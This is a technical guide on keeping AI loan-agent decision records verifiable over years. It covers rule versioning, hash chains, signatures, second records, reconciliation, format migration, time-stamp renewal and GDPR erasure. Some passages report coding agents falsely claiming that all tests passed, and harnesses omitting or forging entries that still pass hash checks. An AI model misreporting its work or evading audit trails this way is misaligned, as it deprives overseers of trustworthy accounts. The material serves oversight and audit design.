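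A new version may also reach different parts of the system at different times. The lender might publish version 4 in its document store on 1 July, update the agent's instructions on 3 July and change the code a week later. The record therefore needs the date on which the version took effect in each part. Without those dates, a reader would probably assume, wrongly, that the agent was using version 4 on 2 July.

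Organisations also add rules to their systems before those rules apply. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a system that checks agents' requests against policy, records when a legal source became available and when its provisions take effect, so that it doesn't test a case against a rule that isn't yet enforceable. The AI Act's postponed logging duties are an example of such a rule.

The policy also has to specify which event determines the version that applies. The applicant in the constructed example applied on 5 March and got a decision on 6 March, and a rule could have changed overnight. TDAN's *Temporal Versioning* describes a health insurance system that had to judge each claim under the patient's plan in force on the date of treatment, which might be a year before the claim arrived. The insurer also had to correct patients' details retroactively without losing the old values. For example,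 a claim for birth control pills might have been refused because the system listed the patient as male. The insurer had to correct the recorded sex for the whole period but keep the mistaken entry, since nothing else would explain the refusal.

### Rules written as code

Code can remove some of the ambiguity in a written rule. Version 3 of C-12 might become a single condition: decline if `(existing + new) / base_pay > 0.40`. This makes clear which kind of pay the rule uses, provided the software fills in `base_pay` correctly.

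*Decision Logs* describes what Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, records. Despite its name, Open Policy Agent is conventional software with no AI model. It loads its rules in packages called bundles. A log entry can include the input, the result, the time, the policy queried and the revision of each bundle at that time. If the rule writers assigned identifiers, the entry also lists the identifiers of the rules that evaluated successfully. If a request was refused because no approving rule succeeded, that list may therefore contain no useful identifier.

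The revision identifies the rules but does not contain them. According to Open Policy Agent's documentation of bundles, it is a string set by the service that publishes the bundle, and the file that holds it is optional. The revision in the sample log entry decodes to only a catalogue name and the number 4071, although it looks like a hash. To read an old decision, someone would need that catalogue and whatever it listed under 4071. The lender should keep every published bundle for as long as it keeps any decision that relied on it, and add a content hash to the revision.

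The engine may also need outside data, such as the reply to a web request. It can save those replies for replay, but it drops them from an entry that would otherwise be too large to send. Administrators can also configure it to erase sensitive fields, and the entry then lists the fields it erased. They can have it discard whole entries too, for example every approval of a certain kind, or any entries above a set number per second. A lender should turn off both kinds of discarding for decisions about applicants.

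*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes another engine, AgenticRei, which checks each action an agent tries to take. AgenticRei saves the rule that matched and a hash of all the rules it had loaded, so an investigator can establish which version was in effect. But it logs the names of attributes without their values. For the constructed loan, the log would show that the engine had checked `base_pay`, but not that the figure was 2,400. According to the paper, fully reproducing a decision would require logging more of the request.

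The engine's log leaves out more when a model reads a prose rule and passes its conclusion to the engine. Suppose C-12 also requires an applicant's income to be "stable". The model reads the applicant's employment history, decides that the income isn't stable, and sends the engine `income_stable: false`. The engine declines the loan and logs its input, rule and result in full. But the model made the contested judgement, and the log records only its conclusion. The lender has to link that input to the model call that produced it, the employment history, and the text the model was interpreting.

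### Rules that need judgement

Keeping the exact text of the policy "income must be stable" doesn't preserve how the agent applied it. One reader might require a permanent contract, and another might accept ten years of regular freelance work.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the same rules producing different judgements. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown over a deadly virus. The model locked them in the elevator for their own safety. After being told that some time had passed, it let them out because further confinement might do more harm than good. The laws had not changed, so a record of their text would not explain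 the different decisions.

Courts also have to interpret ambiguous rules, and He and colleagues describe how legal systems limit the possible readings. Agencies issue guidance that makes vague statutes more precise, judges follow earlier rulings, and established principles of interpretation rule out some readings. Lawmakers also leave documents that help courts understand the reasons for a rule. The team tested two such remedies on 5,000 scenarios drawn from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations: rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the models how to interpret them. Both made the judgements of a panel of models significantly more consistent. Consistent judgements can still be wrong, but they give a later reader a better idea of how the agent would have understood the rule.

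For a lender, the simplest remedy is an interpretive note, such as "income is stable if the applicant has had the same source of income for twelve months". OpenAI's Model Spec includes similar aids, such as lists of factors to weigh and short examples of good and bad answers. The outcome of a case can depend on the note as much as on the rule, so the note needs its own version number and both kinds of date. If the lender writes the note after the refusal, the lender should not present it as the meaning the agent applied at the time.

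Past cases can also help, but they can strongly influence a model. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a refund or claim request and three similar past cases. They chose requests that were close calls for one of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and told every model to decide by the written criteria. Changing the past cases' recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by about 30 to 55 percentage points, even though the request, the policy and the facts of the past cases stayed the same.

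In one test, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its advertised cooperative mode. DeepSeek approved the refund in all six attempts when the past cases ended in approvals, and in none of six when the same cases ended in denials.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded outcomes, DeepSeek approved requests 26 points less often when the past cases' facts supported approval than when they supported denial, perhaps because the requests looked weaker by comparison. A record that listed only the outcomes of past cases, or only their facts, would omit something that can change a decision.

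In a direct comparison, the outcomes of past cases had a much smaller effect when the cases were near-copies of a different request (9 points instead of 43). The experiments also covered refunds and claims rather than loans, and concentrated on requests that could go either way, though those are the decisions people are most likely to dispute. If an agent looks up past cases, its record should include each case's full text, outcome and position in the list.

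Each past case also needs the version number of the rule that decided it. Refusals under version 3's 40% cap would stay in the lender's database after version 5 took effect, and the agent might retrieve them as if they were examples of the new rule. The lender could exclude them or label them clearly, but only if the old cases have version numbers.

A lender can also collect direct evidence of how its agent reads a vague rule. Whenever it changes the rule, the instructions or the model, it can have the agent decide twenty fictional applications several times each and keep the answers. If the March 2026 agent rejected a long-established freelancer nine times out of ten, that is good evidence of what "stable" meant in practice, though it wouldn't prove how the agent had read the word in the disputed case.

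### Who approved, waived or changed a rule

A version number doesn't show who had the authority to adopt the version. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose recording such governance decisions in the same chronological trail as technical events. They define three types, illustrated here with the constructed lender:

- An *Approval* authorises something, such as a dataset, a new model or a wider rollout. The credit committee's adoption of version 4 would be one.
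- A *RiskWaiver* allows a departure from the normal controls, limited in time or scope. Waiver W-3 would fit here.
- An *Attestation* is a statement that something is the case. The head of compliance might attest that the agent's instructions match the text of C-12.

Each event records the person responsible, their reason or statement, what the decision covers, any conditions, and references to supporting documents such as a risk assessment. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that prompts staff for these details and writes them into the trail.

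Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the use of an audit trail with an invented bank. The bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage to a customer, but its underwriters later tell the customer that it is unsuitable. With an audit trail, investigators could establish which model and instructions were live, who had approved them and under what conditions. They would still have to study other logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail can verify the order of events but can't show that one caused another.

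The design needs some additions before a lender can use it to track policies. Its core fields identify the model, the dataset and the deployment, but not the policy. An amendment to C-12 would have to go into a free-form details field, where people might describe it in different ways. Each event also has only one timestamp, so the backdated version 4 would appear on 1 July, and the core fields wouldn't show that it applied from 1 March. The design does let each industry add required fields through a "profile". A lender's profile could require the policy's name and version, its start and end dates, and an approval before any new version reaches the agent.

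The approval should also include the hash of the text that the committee approved. If the committee approves version 4 at 9:00 and an engineer publishes a later draft as version 4 at 9:05, the sequence still looks right. If the hash in the approval matches the hash of the text the agent received, the lender can show that the agent received the approved text. The trail should also show that the person who granted a waiver had the power to do so, because a manager's name on waiver W-3 doesn't prove that the manager could raise the cap to 42%.

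### Judging the old decision and making a new one

When the constructed applicant complains in September 2027, the lender must separately answer whether the refusal was right under the rule in force at the time and whether it would refuse the same application today. The first question requires version 3 with its definitions, the waivers in force on 6 March 2026 and the applicant's figures as the agent received them. The second requires version 5. The applicant fails under both versions, so the refusal was right and the lender would still refuse.

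Because the two answers agree, a lender could easily give the applicant the current calculation as the reason for the old refusal. But the answers would differ if the applicant had averaged 500 euros of overtime instead of 300. Version 3 would still have given 41.25% and a refusal, while version 5 would give 990 / 2,900 = 34.1% and an approval. A lender that ran only the current rule would conclude that its agent had made a mistake in March 2026, and might apologise for a correct decision. The applicant's remedy would be to apply again.

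OpenAI encountered a mild version of this problem when it compared how well successive models followed the Model Spec. It reported broad improvement over time, but noted that a small part of the difference came from judging older models by newer policies.

Running the March 2026 figures through version 5 only shows how the rule change affects the old case. By September 2027 the applicant may have had a pay rise or paid off a debt, so to decide whether to offer a loan now, the lender has to ask for their current income and repayments. It should store the new decision in its own record, with a link to the earlier one.

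## Choosing who writes the record and how it is protected from change

Even a complete record of the constructed loan, with the right version of every rule, would come almost entirely from the lender's own harness. If the applicant suspects that someone changed the record after 6 March 2026, a seal (a hash chain or signature that reveals later changes) can help settle the question. A seal can't settle whether the harness wrote something false or left something out on the day itself, so the lender also needs an account from another writer.

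### Sealing three entries

Suppose the harness writes three entries about the constructed loan. It calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. The short codes stand for full hashes.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income tool replied "income: 2450" | None | 4be2… |
| 2 | Model answered "declined" | 4be2… | 90c7… |
| 3 | Loan system confirmed "declined" | 90c7… | e15a… |

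A reader checks the chain by recalculating every hash. If someone has changed 2450 to 3450 in entry 1, that entry's recalculated hash no longer matches 4be2…. If they also replace the stored hash, the mismatch moves to entry 2, which still contains the old hash. Removing entry 2 breaks the chain too, because entry 3 still contains entry 2's hash, 90c7….

Removing entry 3 does not break the hash chain, because the first two entries still fit together. Rewriting the whole file also goes unnoticed, because the hash function is public and anyone who can replace the file can edit entry 1 and recalculate all three hashes. *Traceable World State* (2026) points out this weakness in its own log for robots.

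Signatures make a rewrite harder. The harness uses a secret key to calculate a signature for each hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures, but nobody can produce new ones without the secret key. An employee who edits entry 1 and recalculates the chain can't sign the new hashes. Whoever controls the key still can, including the people who run the harness if the harness holds it. Signatures also don't expose the removal of entry 3 if its signature is removed with it. Sharif's log format requires the chain but makes signatures optional, so a log can comply with the format and still be completely rewritten.

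### Append-only storage and outside checkpoints

Append-only storage blocks changes instead of revealing them afterwards. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether outsiders can check agents' records, used a database table to which the writing program could only add rows. An automatic rule rejected every edit and deletion, but the table's owner could still switch that rule off or empty the table. The lender should therefore give ownership of the table to a team that doesn't run the agent. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that NIST's catalogue of security controls includes both separation of duties and the protection of audit information.

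A checkpoint is a copy of the latest hash, held by another party. Suppose the lender sends e15a… to a time-stamping service at 11:00 on 6 March 2026. Any later change to the three entries produces a hash that doesn't match the service's copy. Removing entry 3 would also be detectable, because no remaining entry has that hash. New entries don't have this protection until the next checkpoint, so if the lender sends one a month, someone could have up to a month to rewrite them.

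The operator of a log could also show one history to an auditor and another to a court, which *Fortress* (2026) calls a split-view attack. The auditor and the court would notice only if they compared checkpoints. Transparency logs make this comparison easier by publishing signed summaries of an append-only log. As *VCT* (2026) explains, outsiders can check that the log contains a given entry and that each new summary only adds to earlier ones. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) puts its checkpoints on a public blockchain, mainly for disputes between organisations. A lender that answers to one supervisor probably needs only the time-stamping service.

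| Protection | Effective against | Not effective against |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Edits and removals in the middle of the log | A complete rewrite; removal of the last entries |
| Signature on each hash | A rewrite by anyone without the key | A rewrite by the key's holder; removal of the last entries |
| Append-only storage | Edits and deletions by ordinary users | The storage's owner |
| Checkpoint with another party | Any later change to the entries it covers | Changes before the checkpoint |

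Few agent systems go even this far. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found tamper-evident or cryptographic protection in only two of the approaches it surveyed.

### Sealed records that are false or incomplete

All four protections apply only to what the harness wrote. If a tool sends two income replies and the harness keeps only the second, the entries, hashes, signatures and checkpoint are the same as if the tool had replied once, so checking them cannot show which happened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves this formally. In its constructed example, an agent's signed log of three emails passes every check, although the company's mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account.

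A British case that did not involve AI shows how this can matter in court. The Post Office kept its branch accounts on Fujitsu's Horizon system. Fujitsu's *Horizon Data Integrity* lists checks for retrieving audit data, which cover file seals, corrupted transactions and missing records. In August 2023 the Post Office requested data on the Apex Corner branch for a former subpostmaster's appeal, according to a transcript from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). The data lacked 13 transactions, even though the system's design included such checks. The subpostmaster had flagged them in March 2008, and Fujitsu staff had put them back into the system remotely a month later, The Independent reported. A Fujitsu developer told the inquiry that the gap would very probably have stayed hidden without material that the subpostmaster produced.

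An agent's summary of its own work is another unreliable account. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' reports with the logs of the same sessions. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed only that it had read files and searched the text of the tests. If a harness stores such a summary in a sealed record, the seal also protects the false statement from change.

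### The Hearsay study

Dai and colleagues checked whether sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, OpenHands and aider, keep a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. A language model read each framework's source code and had to quote the lines that supported its verdict, and a model from another company repeated the review. Neither model found such a record in any of the frameworks. Three keep an append-only log written by their own software, and the other thirteen keep no such log.

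The team then added a hash chain to aider's record and made aider falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a claim the model never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, produced incomplete records even when nobody had tampered with them. It accepts only one tool call per reply. When GPT-5.5 sent several, or included an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, for a total of 37 of the 412 calls the model sent. Of the study's 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

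Careful reading doesn't solve the problem. The team copied 115 records from five harnesses and removed, changed or added one item in each copy. Three AI models and a panel of people then judged the originals and copies separately.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
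| Human panel, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught more alterations mainly because it was more likely to call any record altered. The models correctly named the software fault that a run had dealt with in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An investigator can therefore reach a plausible and even correct conclusion from a record without being able to confirm it.

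The remedy that worked was a second record, a ledger that the team's test environment kept outside the harness. It logged every message to and from the model, every process the harness started and every file that changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's record. For the main test, the team fixed the comparison rules before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The software reported 64 of 66 alterations. In the 84 unaltered records, it found nothing unsupported by the ledger. It reported missing items in 15 of them, but SWE-agent really had lost those calls.

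These results come from favourable conditions. The tasks were all coding tasks of at most seven minutes, run in a test environment that had access to all traffic between the harness and the model. A lender's agent relies on outside services whose internal work no such environment can log. In an earlier test, the comparison rules also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, even with the exceptions the team had named in advance. The team reduced this to one only by adding exceptions later. A lender should expect similar false alarms when it starts.

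The ledger's operator could also rewrite the ledger. To check for this, the team retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls and found they matched the ledger exactly. In later runs with two more harnesses, the team obtained copies of only 426 of 584 calls, so this safeguard isn't always available.

### Choosing a second writer

The lender in the constructed example has four realistic candidates.

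| Second writer | What its account covers | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway, a relay for all traffic with the model | Instructions, tool replies as the model received them, and the model's answers | Whether the refusal took effect; any change the harness made to a tool's reply before passing it on | Another copy of sensitive text; about a millisecond per call in the Hearsay study |
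| Authorization server, which issues permissions | Who allowed the agent to act, when and within what limits | The data behind the decision; whether the agent acted | A permission for every action or batch of actions |
| Receiving system, here the income tool or the loan system | The request as it arrived, and the reply or change that followed | Requests that never arrived; the agent's instructions | The supplier's cooperation |
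| Model provider's own copy | The same text as the gateway, outside the lender's control | Everything a gateway misses; calls the provider didn't store | Retrieving copies while they exist |

The choice of a second writer depends on what the lender needs to guard against. A separate component is enough to reveal a fault in the harness, even if the same engineers run both. Guarding against a dishonest engineer requires another team to run the second writer, with its own passwords and keys. An applicant who distrusts the whole lender will give more weight to a record from the income tool's supplier or the model's provider.

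A gateway can record false data if the harness alters the data before the model receives it. Dai and colleagues tested this by having a harness change failing test results into passing ones, both in its own record and in what it sent to the model. The ledger of model traffic then contained the false result too. The log of processes showed the failure in all 11 runs where the harness had a failing result to change, because each test program had reported its failure to the operating system. For the constructed loan, if the harness changed the income figure on its way to the model, the gateway would record the wrong figure. The equivalent evidence would be the income supplier's own log.

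An authorization server is most useful for settling who approved something. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes an agent whose chat window recorded a user's confirmation before the agent sent an email, but the server had no permission on file for that email. A confirmation recorded by the agent's own software is only the agent's account. The permission should also specify details such as the application number and the power to decline that application. The IETF's AIMS draft omits these details from its minimum list of audit fields, so the lender would have to add them.

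*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call sign a receipt stating what arrived and what the service returned. The service signs with a key that the agent's operator doesn't have, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. A receipt takes 467 bytes and about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time.

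Receipts don't guarantee a complete or accurate record. An agent that never calls a service leaves no receipt, and a service that colludes with the operator can sign a false one. The log could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and each of the ten would pass every check. According to Figuera, no service had adopted the scheme. Until some do, the lender can get much of the benefit from a contract requiring the income supplier to log its replies and hand over the relevant entries on request.

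*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an IETF draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), proposes that users, agents and services each record their own part of an interaction under a shared identifier. In its example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket after the request passes through agents at a booking agency and an airline. Without separate records from each party, the user can't tell whose agent made the mistake. The draft acknowledges that its design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if the operators all collude.

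### Comparing the accounts in both directions

Reconciliation means comparing the harness's record with the other accounts, item by item. In a variant of the constructed loan example, the income tool replies twice, and the harness's record also has an entry for a review by an employee.

| Event | Harness's record | Other account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income reply of 2,650 euros | No entry | Supplier's log: sent at 10:14:04 | Missing from the record |
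| Income reply of 2,450 euros | 10:14:05 | Supplier's log: sent at 10:14:05 | Match |
| Employee approves the refusal | 10:14:07 | Authorization server: no entry | Unsupported |
| Status changed to "declined" | 10:14:09 | Loan system: 10:14:09 | Match |

Checking that each entry in the supplier's log appears in the harness's record reveals the missing reply. The omission matters because the applicant's repayments are only 39.2% of 2,650 euros, under the 40% cap. Checking that the other accounts support each entry in the harness's record reveals the unsupported approval. A check in only one direction would have missed one of these problems. If the harness had changed a figure instead of dropping it, either check would have found the mismatch, since each account would contain a figure the other lacked.

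A mismatch warrants investigation but doesn't prove misconduct. The harness may have lost the first reply, the agent may have made the call outside its logged path, or an employee may have used the agent's account. Giving each agent an account that nobody else can use rules out the last explanation. The missing approval is weak evidence unless the authorization server's log is complete for that period. If the lender has lost that log, it remains unclear whether the call was approved.

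For the accounts to match up, the lender has to send the decision number with every lookup, permission request and status change.

The lender should run the comparison daily and keep the result with the decision record. If it waits until the dispute in September 2027, the supplier may have deleted its log. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies within 24 hours of the calls.

It should also compare totals, because item-by-item matching starts from a decision record and can't find a decision that was never recorded. If the loan system shows 16,412 automated decisions in a month and the lender has only 16,409 decision records, three decisions have no record.

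### Keeping the second account small

Keeping a second account can double the amount of sensitive data and the cost of storing it. A gateway that copies every request creates another copy of each applicant's finances, which more people can reach and another system can leak. The ledger in the Hearsay study took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, mostly because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the team kept each version. The content it needed was 1.08 times the size of the records.

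The second account doesn't have to contain everything. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends keeping only the fields that the check uses and limiting access and retention. For the constructed loan, these fields could be the decision number, the type of event, the time and a hash of the content. One of Figuera's receipts is 467 bytes. At that size per event, three events for each of the lender's 200,000 decisions a year would take up about 280 MB, compared with 36 GB for the full requests.

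Hashing alone may not hide a monthly income, because incomes fall within a narrow range and someone could hash every plausible figure until one matched. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this. Publishing hashes can also reveal when an interaction took place. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that an entry in a transparency log shows that an interaction happened at a certain time, even if its content stays hidden.

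The lender can also learn less from a small account. If the hashes of an income reply don't match, the lender knows that the two accounts differ but not which figure the supplier sent. It can usually ask the supplier, which keeps the figure for its own purposes. The loan system also keeps its own history of status changes. Using these existing accounts adds little new personal data, so the lender should start with them. If it also runs a gateway, it could keep the full text for a few days, compare it with the harness's record, and then delete everything except the hashes and any text involved in a mismatch.

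## Keeping records readable, verifiable and lawful for years

The full version of the constructed loan record still has to survive until the dispute in September 2027. Before then, the lender may change its log format, the cryptography behind its seals may weaken, data protection law may require deletions, and other companies may erase their copies.

### Giving the log format its own version

Every log has a schema, which lists its fields and their types. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft format for recording agents' conversations, defines its schema in CDDL, a notation that lets software check whether a record fits the format. Like a tool's schema, a log's schema usually doesn't explain what each field means, so the lender also needs a data dictionary, which gives each field's meaning, unit, source and permitted values.

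Both documents change, so each edition needs a version number and each record has to show which edition it follows. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends adding the versions of the schema, the harness and the model to every entry. The schema needs its own number because the harness can change many times without affecting the format. Sharif's log format has no field for this, so a lender that adopts it would have to add one. Field names in new formats also change fairly often. According to Darinor, OpenTelemetry's names for sessions, agent identities and handoffs between agents have changed between releases.

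Suppose the constructed lender replaces log format 1.2 with format 2.0 in January 2027 and converts its old records. These are four fields from the record of 6 March 2026:

| Field in format 2.0 | In format 1.2 | After a careless conversion | After a careful conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `net_income` | Had the name `income` | Blank | 2450 (renamed from `income`) |
| `second_job_income` | Did not exist | Blank | Not captured: format 1.2 had no such field |
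| `joint_borrower` | "Withheld" in the applicant's copy | Blank | Withheld: the records team holds the name |
| `employee_reviewer` | "Not applicable" | Blank | Not applicable: mandate M-7 allowed the agent to decline alone |

The careless conversion produces four identical blanks with four different causes. The blank for a second job could do the most harm. The applicant's repayments of 1,040 euros would have been within the 40% cap on an income of 2,600 euros, 150 more than the recorded 2,450. If C-12 counted pay from a second job, the dispute could depend on whether the applicant had one, and a reader who takes the blank to mean "no second job" would miss that question.

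Default values can mislead in the same way. The August 2026 version of Sharif's format has an optional field for the component that wrote the record. If the field is missing, the reader should assume the agent wrote it. The March version had no such field, so anyone who applies the August default to a March record written by a gateway will wrongly conclude that the agent wrote it. Readers therefore have to interpret each record using the schema it was written under.

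Reusing an old field name with a new meaning is worse than renaming a field. If format 2.0 used `income` for pay before tax, a search across both formats would mix two kinds of figures without any warning.

### Converting records without losing the originals

The lender should keep the original of every record it converts, because the seal covers the original's exact characters. In Sharif's format, each hash covers all the fields of the previous record, so renaming one field breaks the chain. Conversion can also lose information. The format allows exports to CSV, a simple spreadsheet format, but the standard columns don't include the model's identifier, so Sharif forbids using a CSV export as the authoritative record.

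A careful conversion has four steps:

1. Keep the original file and its seal unchanged.
2. Write the converted copy as a new file, with its own hash and a link to the original.
3. Record the conversion itself: the date, the program and its version, both format versions, how each old field maps to a new one, and anything the new format can't hold.
4. Compare the number of records before and after, then have someone answer the same questions from a sample of old and new copies.

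If a later reader finds a strange value, the conversion record shows whether to blame the harness or the conversion program.

The lender can also leave old records in format 1.2 and have its viewing software translate each one when someone opens it. This avoids storing a second copy of each applicant's data, but it works only as long as the lender keeps the old schema and data dictionary.

### Renewing time-stamps before they weaken

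Seals lose their value as hash functions and signature algorithms weaken and the certificates behind signatures expire. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), an internet standard also known as RFC 4998, describes how to renew the evidence before that happens. It is meant for archives that may have to keep signed data for 30 years or more.

A time-stamp is a signed statement from an outside service that a particular hash existed at a particular time. The lender can cover a whole day's records with one time-stamp. It hashes each file, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair and repeats until one hash remains. This structure is called a hash tree, and the service time-stamps only the top hash. The constructed lender makes 200,000 decisions a year, or about 550 a day, so linking one record to the top hash takes about ten other hashes, or 320 bytes. If the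 lender later deletes a record, it can still prove that the others existed, because those proofs need only the deleted record's hash, not its contents.

Gondrom and colleagues provide two ways to renew a time-stamp:

- **Time-stamp renewal** adds a new time-stamp that covers the old one. It is enough if the old signature algorithm is weakening or a certificate is about to expire. Nobody has to open the records.
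- **Hash-tree renewal** is necessary if the hash function used in the tree is weakening. The lender hashes every surviving file again with a stronger function, along with the earlier time-stamps, and gets a new time-stamp for the result.

The lender has to renew the time-stamp before the old signature method fails. After that, someone could write a false record, forge a time-stamp from 2026 and have it renewed like a genuine one. A renewal from June 2027 proves that the time-stamp already existed by then, before such forgery was possible.

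Nobody can be sure how much warning there will be. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods, but said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed a US government call for everyone to move as soon as possible (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026).

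A lender can't tell from these statements whether its own seals are affected. It should list the algorithms behind its hashes, signatures and time-stamps, and plan how to renew each.

The hypothetical timeline below covers the agent's technical documentation, which the lender keeps for ten years and puts in the same hash tree as the loan decisions of 6 March 2026. The later events are assumptions, not forecasts.

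| Date | Event | What the lender does |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026 | The documentation and the day's decision records are ready | Builds the hash tree and gets a time-stamp for the top hash |
| June 2027 | The time-stamping service adopts a post-quantum signature | Gets a new time-stamp covering the 2026 one |
| April 2028 | The retention period for undisputed loan records ends | Deletes those records; the proof for the documentation still works |
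| 2031 | The certificate behind the 2027 time-stamp is about to expire | Gets a new time-stamp covering the 2027 one |
| 2033 | Experts advise replacing the hash function | Hashes the surviving files again and gets a time-stamp for the new tree |
| March 2036 | The ten years end | Deletes the documentation and its time-stamps, unless a dispute is open |

In 2035, an auditor would check that each time-stamp was still valid when the next one was issued, and that the latest one is still valid. The auditor would also need the certificates and the lists of revoked certificates from each date, so the lender has to save these with the time-stamps. *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* in Bouncy Castle, an open-source cryptography library, already supports both kinds of renewal.

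Sharif's format has an optional field for an outside time-stamp, but adding a renewed time-stamp to an old record would change the record's hash. The lender should therefore keep renewals in a separate file, which RFC 4998 allows. The renewals also have to cover its store of shared texts. If the hash function weakens, someone could prepare two versions of a rule with the same hash, and the hash in a decision record would no longer identify which version the agent received.

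### Erasing personal data while keeping the context

The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to erase it once they no longer need it. People can also ask for erasure, but an organisation can keep data it needs for a legal obligation or a legal claim. The lender can therefore usually keep the evidence behind a refusal while the applicant could still sue, but it can't keep everything about the applicant indefinitely in case it proves useful.

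A hash chain makes erasure harder because any deletion looks like tampering. The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, addresses the same problem in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines only partly cover chains that a single organisation controls, but the board suggests that their safeguards could be useful for those too. It does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse, and warns that if the designers did not plan for deletion, the operator may have to delete the entire chain.

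The lender has four main ways to limit or remove personal data:

| Method | What the lender does | What a later reader can still follow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Removes names and other identifying details from the text | The rule, the figures and the outcome, but not whose they are | The remaining details may still identify the applicant |
| Pseudonyms | Replaces each name with a code and keeps the list of codes elsewhere | The whole decision, and which other decisions concern the same person | The record remains personal data while the lender has the list |
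| Separate storage | Keeps personal data in its own store, with a link from the decision record | Everything until the lender deletes the personal data; then only the rule, the system and the steps | The lender also has to find every backup |
| Deleting a key | Encrypts each applicant's data with a separate key, then destroys the key | The same as after deletion from separate storage | Someone may have copied the key, or the encryption may fail |

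Redaction can replace an exact figure with a range instead of removing it. In the constructed record, the lender could replace the income of 2,450 euros with the range 2,400 to 2,500. Repayments of 1,040 euros are between 41.6% and 43.3% of any income in that range, so a reader can still confirm that the applicant exceeded the 40% cap. A range of 2,400 to 2,700 would be too wide, because the same repayments are only 38.5% of 2,700. Someone who knows the rule has to choose the range, since a general privacy tool wouldn't take the cap into account.

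Deleting a key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable at once, including backups and converted versions. But the EDPB points out that the data stays unreadable only until someone breaks the algorithm, and only if nobody has leaked the key. An old backup could therefore become readable years later. Encryption also complicates time-stamps. Gondrom and colleagues explain that a time-stamp on an encrypted file covers those exact bits, so the lender can't move the file to stronger encryption without losing the proof. The time-stamp also doesn't always prove what the unencrypted text was, because someone might be able to choose another key that decrypts the file to different text.

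For chained records, the EDPB prefers storing the personal data elsewhere and putting only a form of proof in the chain, such as a hash calculated with a secret key. After the lender deletes the data and the secret key, nobody should be able to link the hash to the applicant, and the chain still passes its checks. Until then, the hash counts as personal data. It is less clear whether a hash or an encrypted file can ever become anonymous. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a law firm's note, criticises the final guidelines for not offering more guidance on this after a recent ruling by the EU's Court of Justice.

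Erasure can also remove too much. The EDPB describes an anonymised entry that has "lost all its semantics" and remains only so that people can check the other entries. The lender can avoid this by separating personal data from the rest of the record on the day of the decision. The text of C-12, the tool definitions, the agent's mandate and the model's identifier contain no information about the applicant, so they can stay in the sealed part of the record. After the lender erases the personal data, a reader can still see how the agent decided such cases in March 2026, though not why it declined this applicant.

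### Records that contain only hashes

Some designs, including Sharif's format, avoid the conflict with data protection law by storing hashes instead of the content. A reader can use a hash to check that a surviving document is unchanged, but can't recover a lost document from it.

In the constructed dispute, the applicant might still have the original file of the refusal letter. If its hash matches the one in the log, both sides know the text is genuine. A scan of the printed letter wouldn't match, even if every word were the same. The applicant never received the income tool's reply, and the lender, the income supplier and the model's provider may all have deleted their copies. The reply's hash in the log would then prove only that some reply existed.

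A missing document also makes hash-tree renewal impossible, because the lender can't calculate a new hash without the text. Once the old hash function becomes weak enough, a document that matches the old hash may be a forgery.

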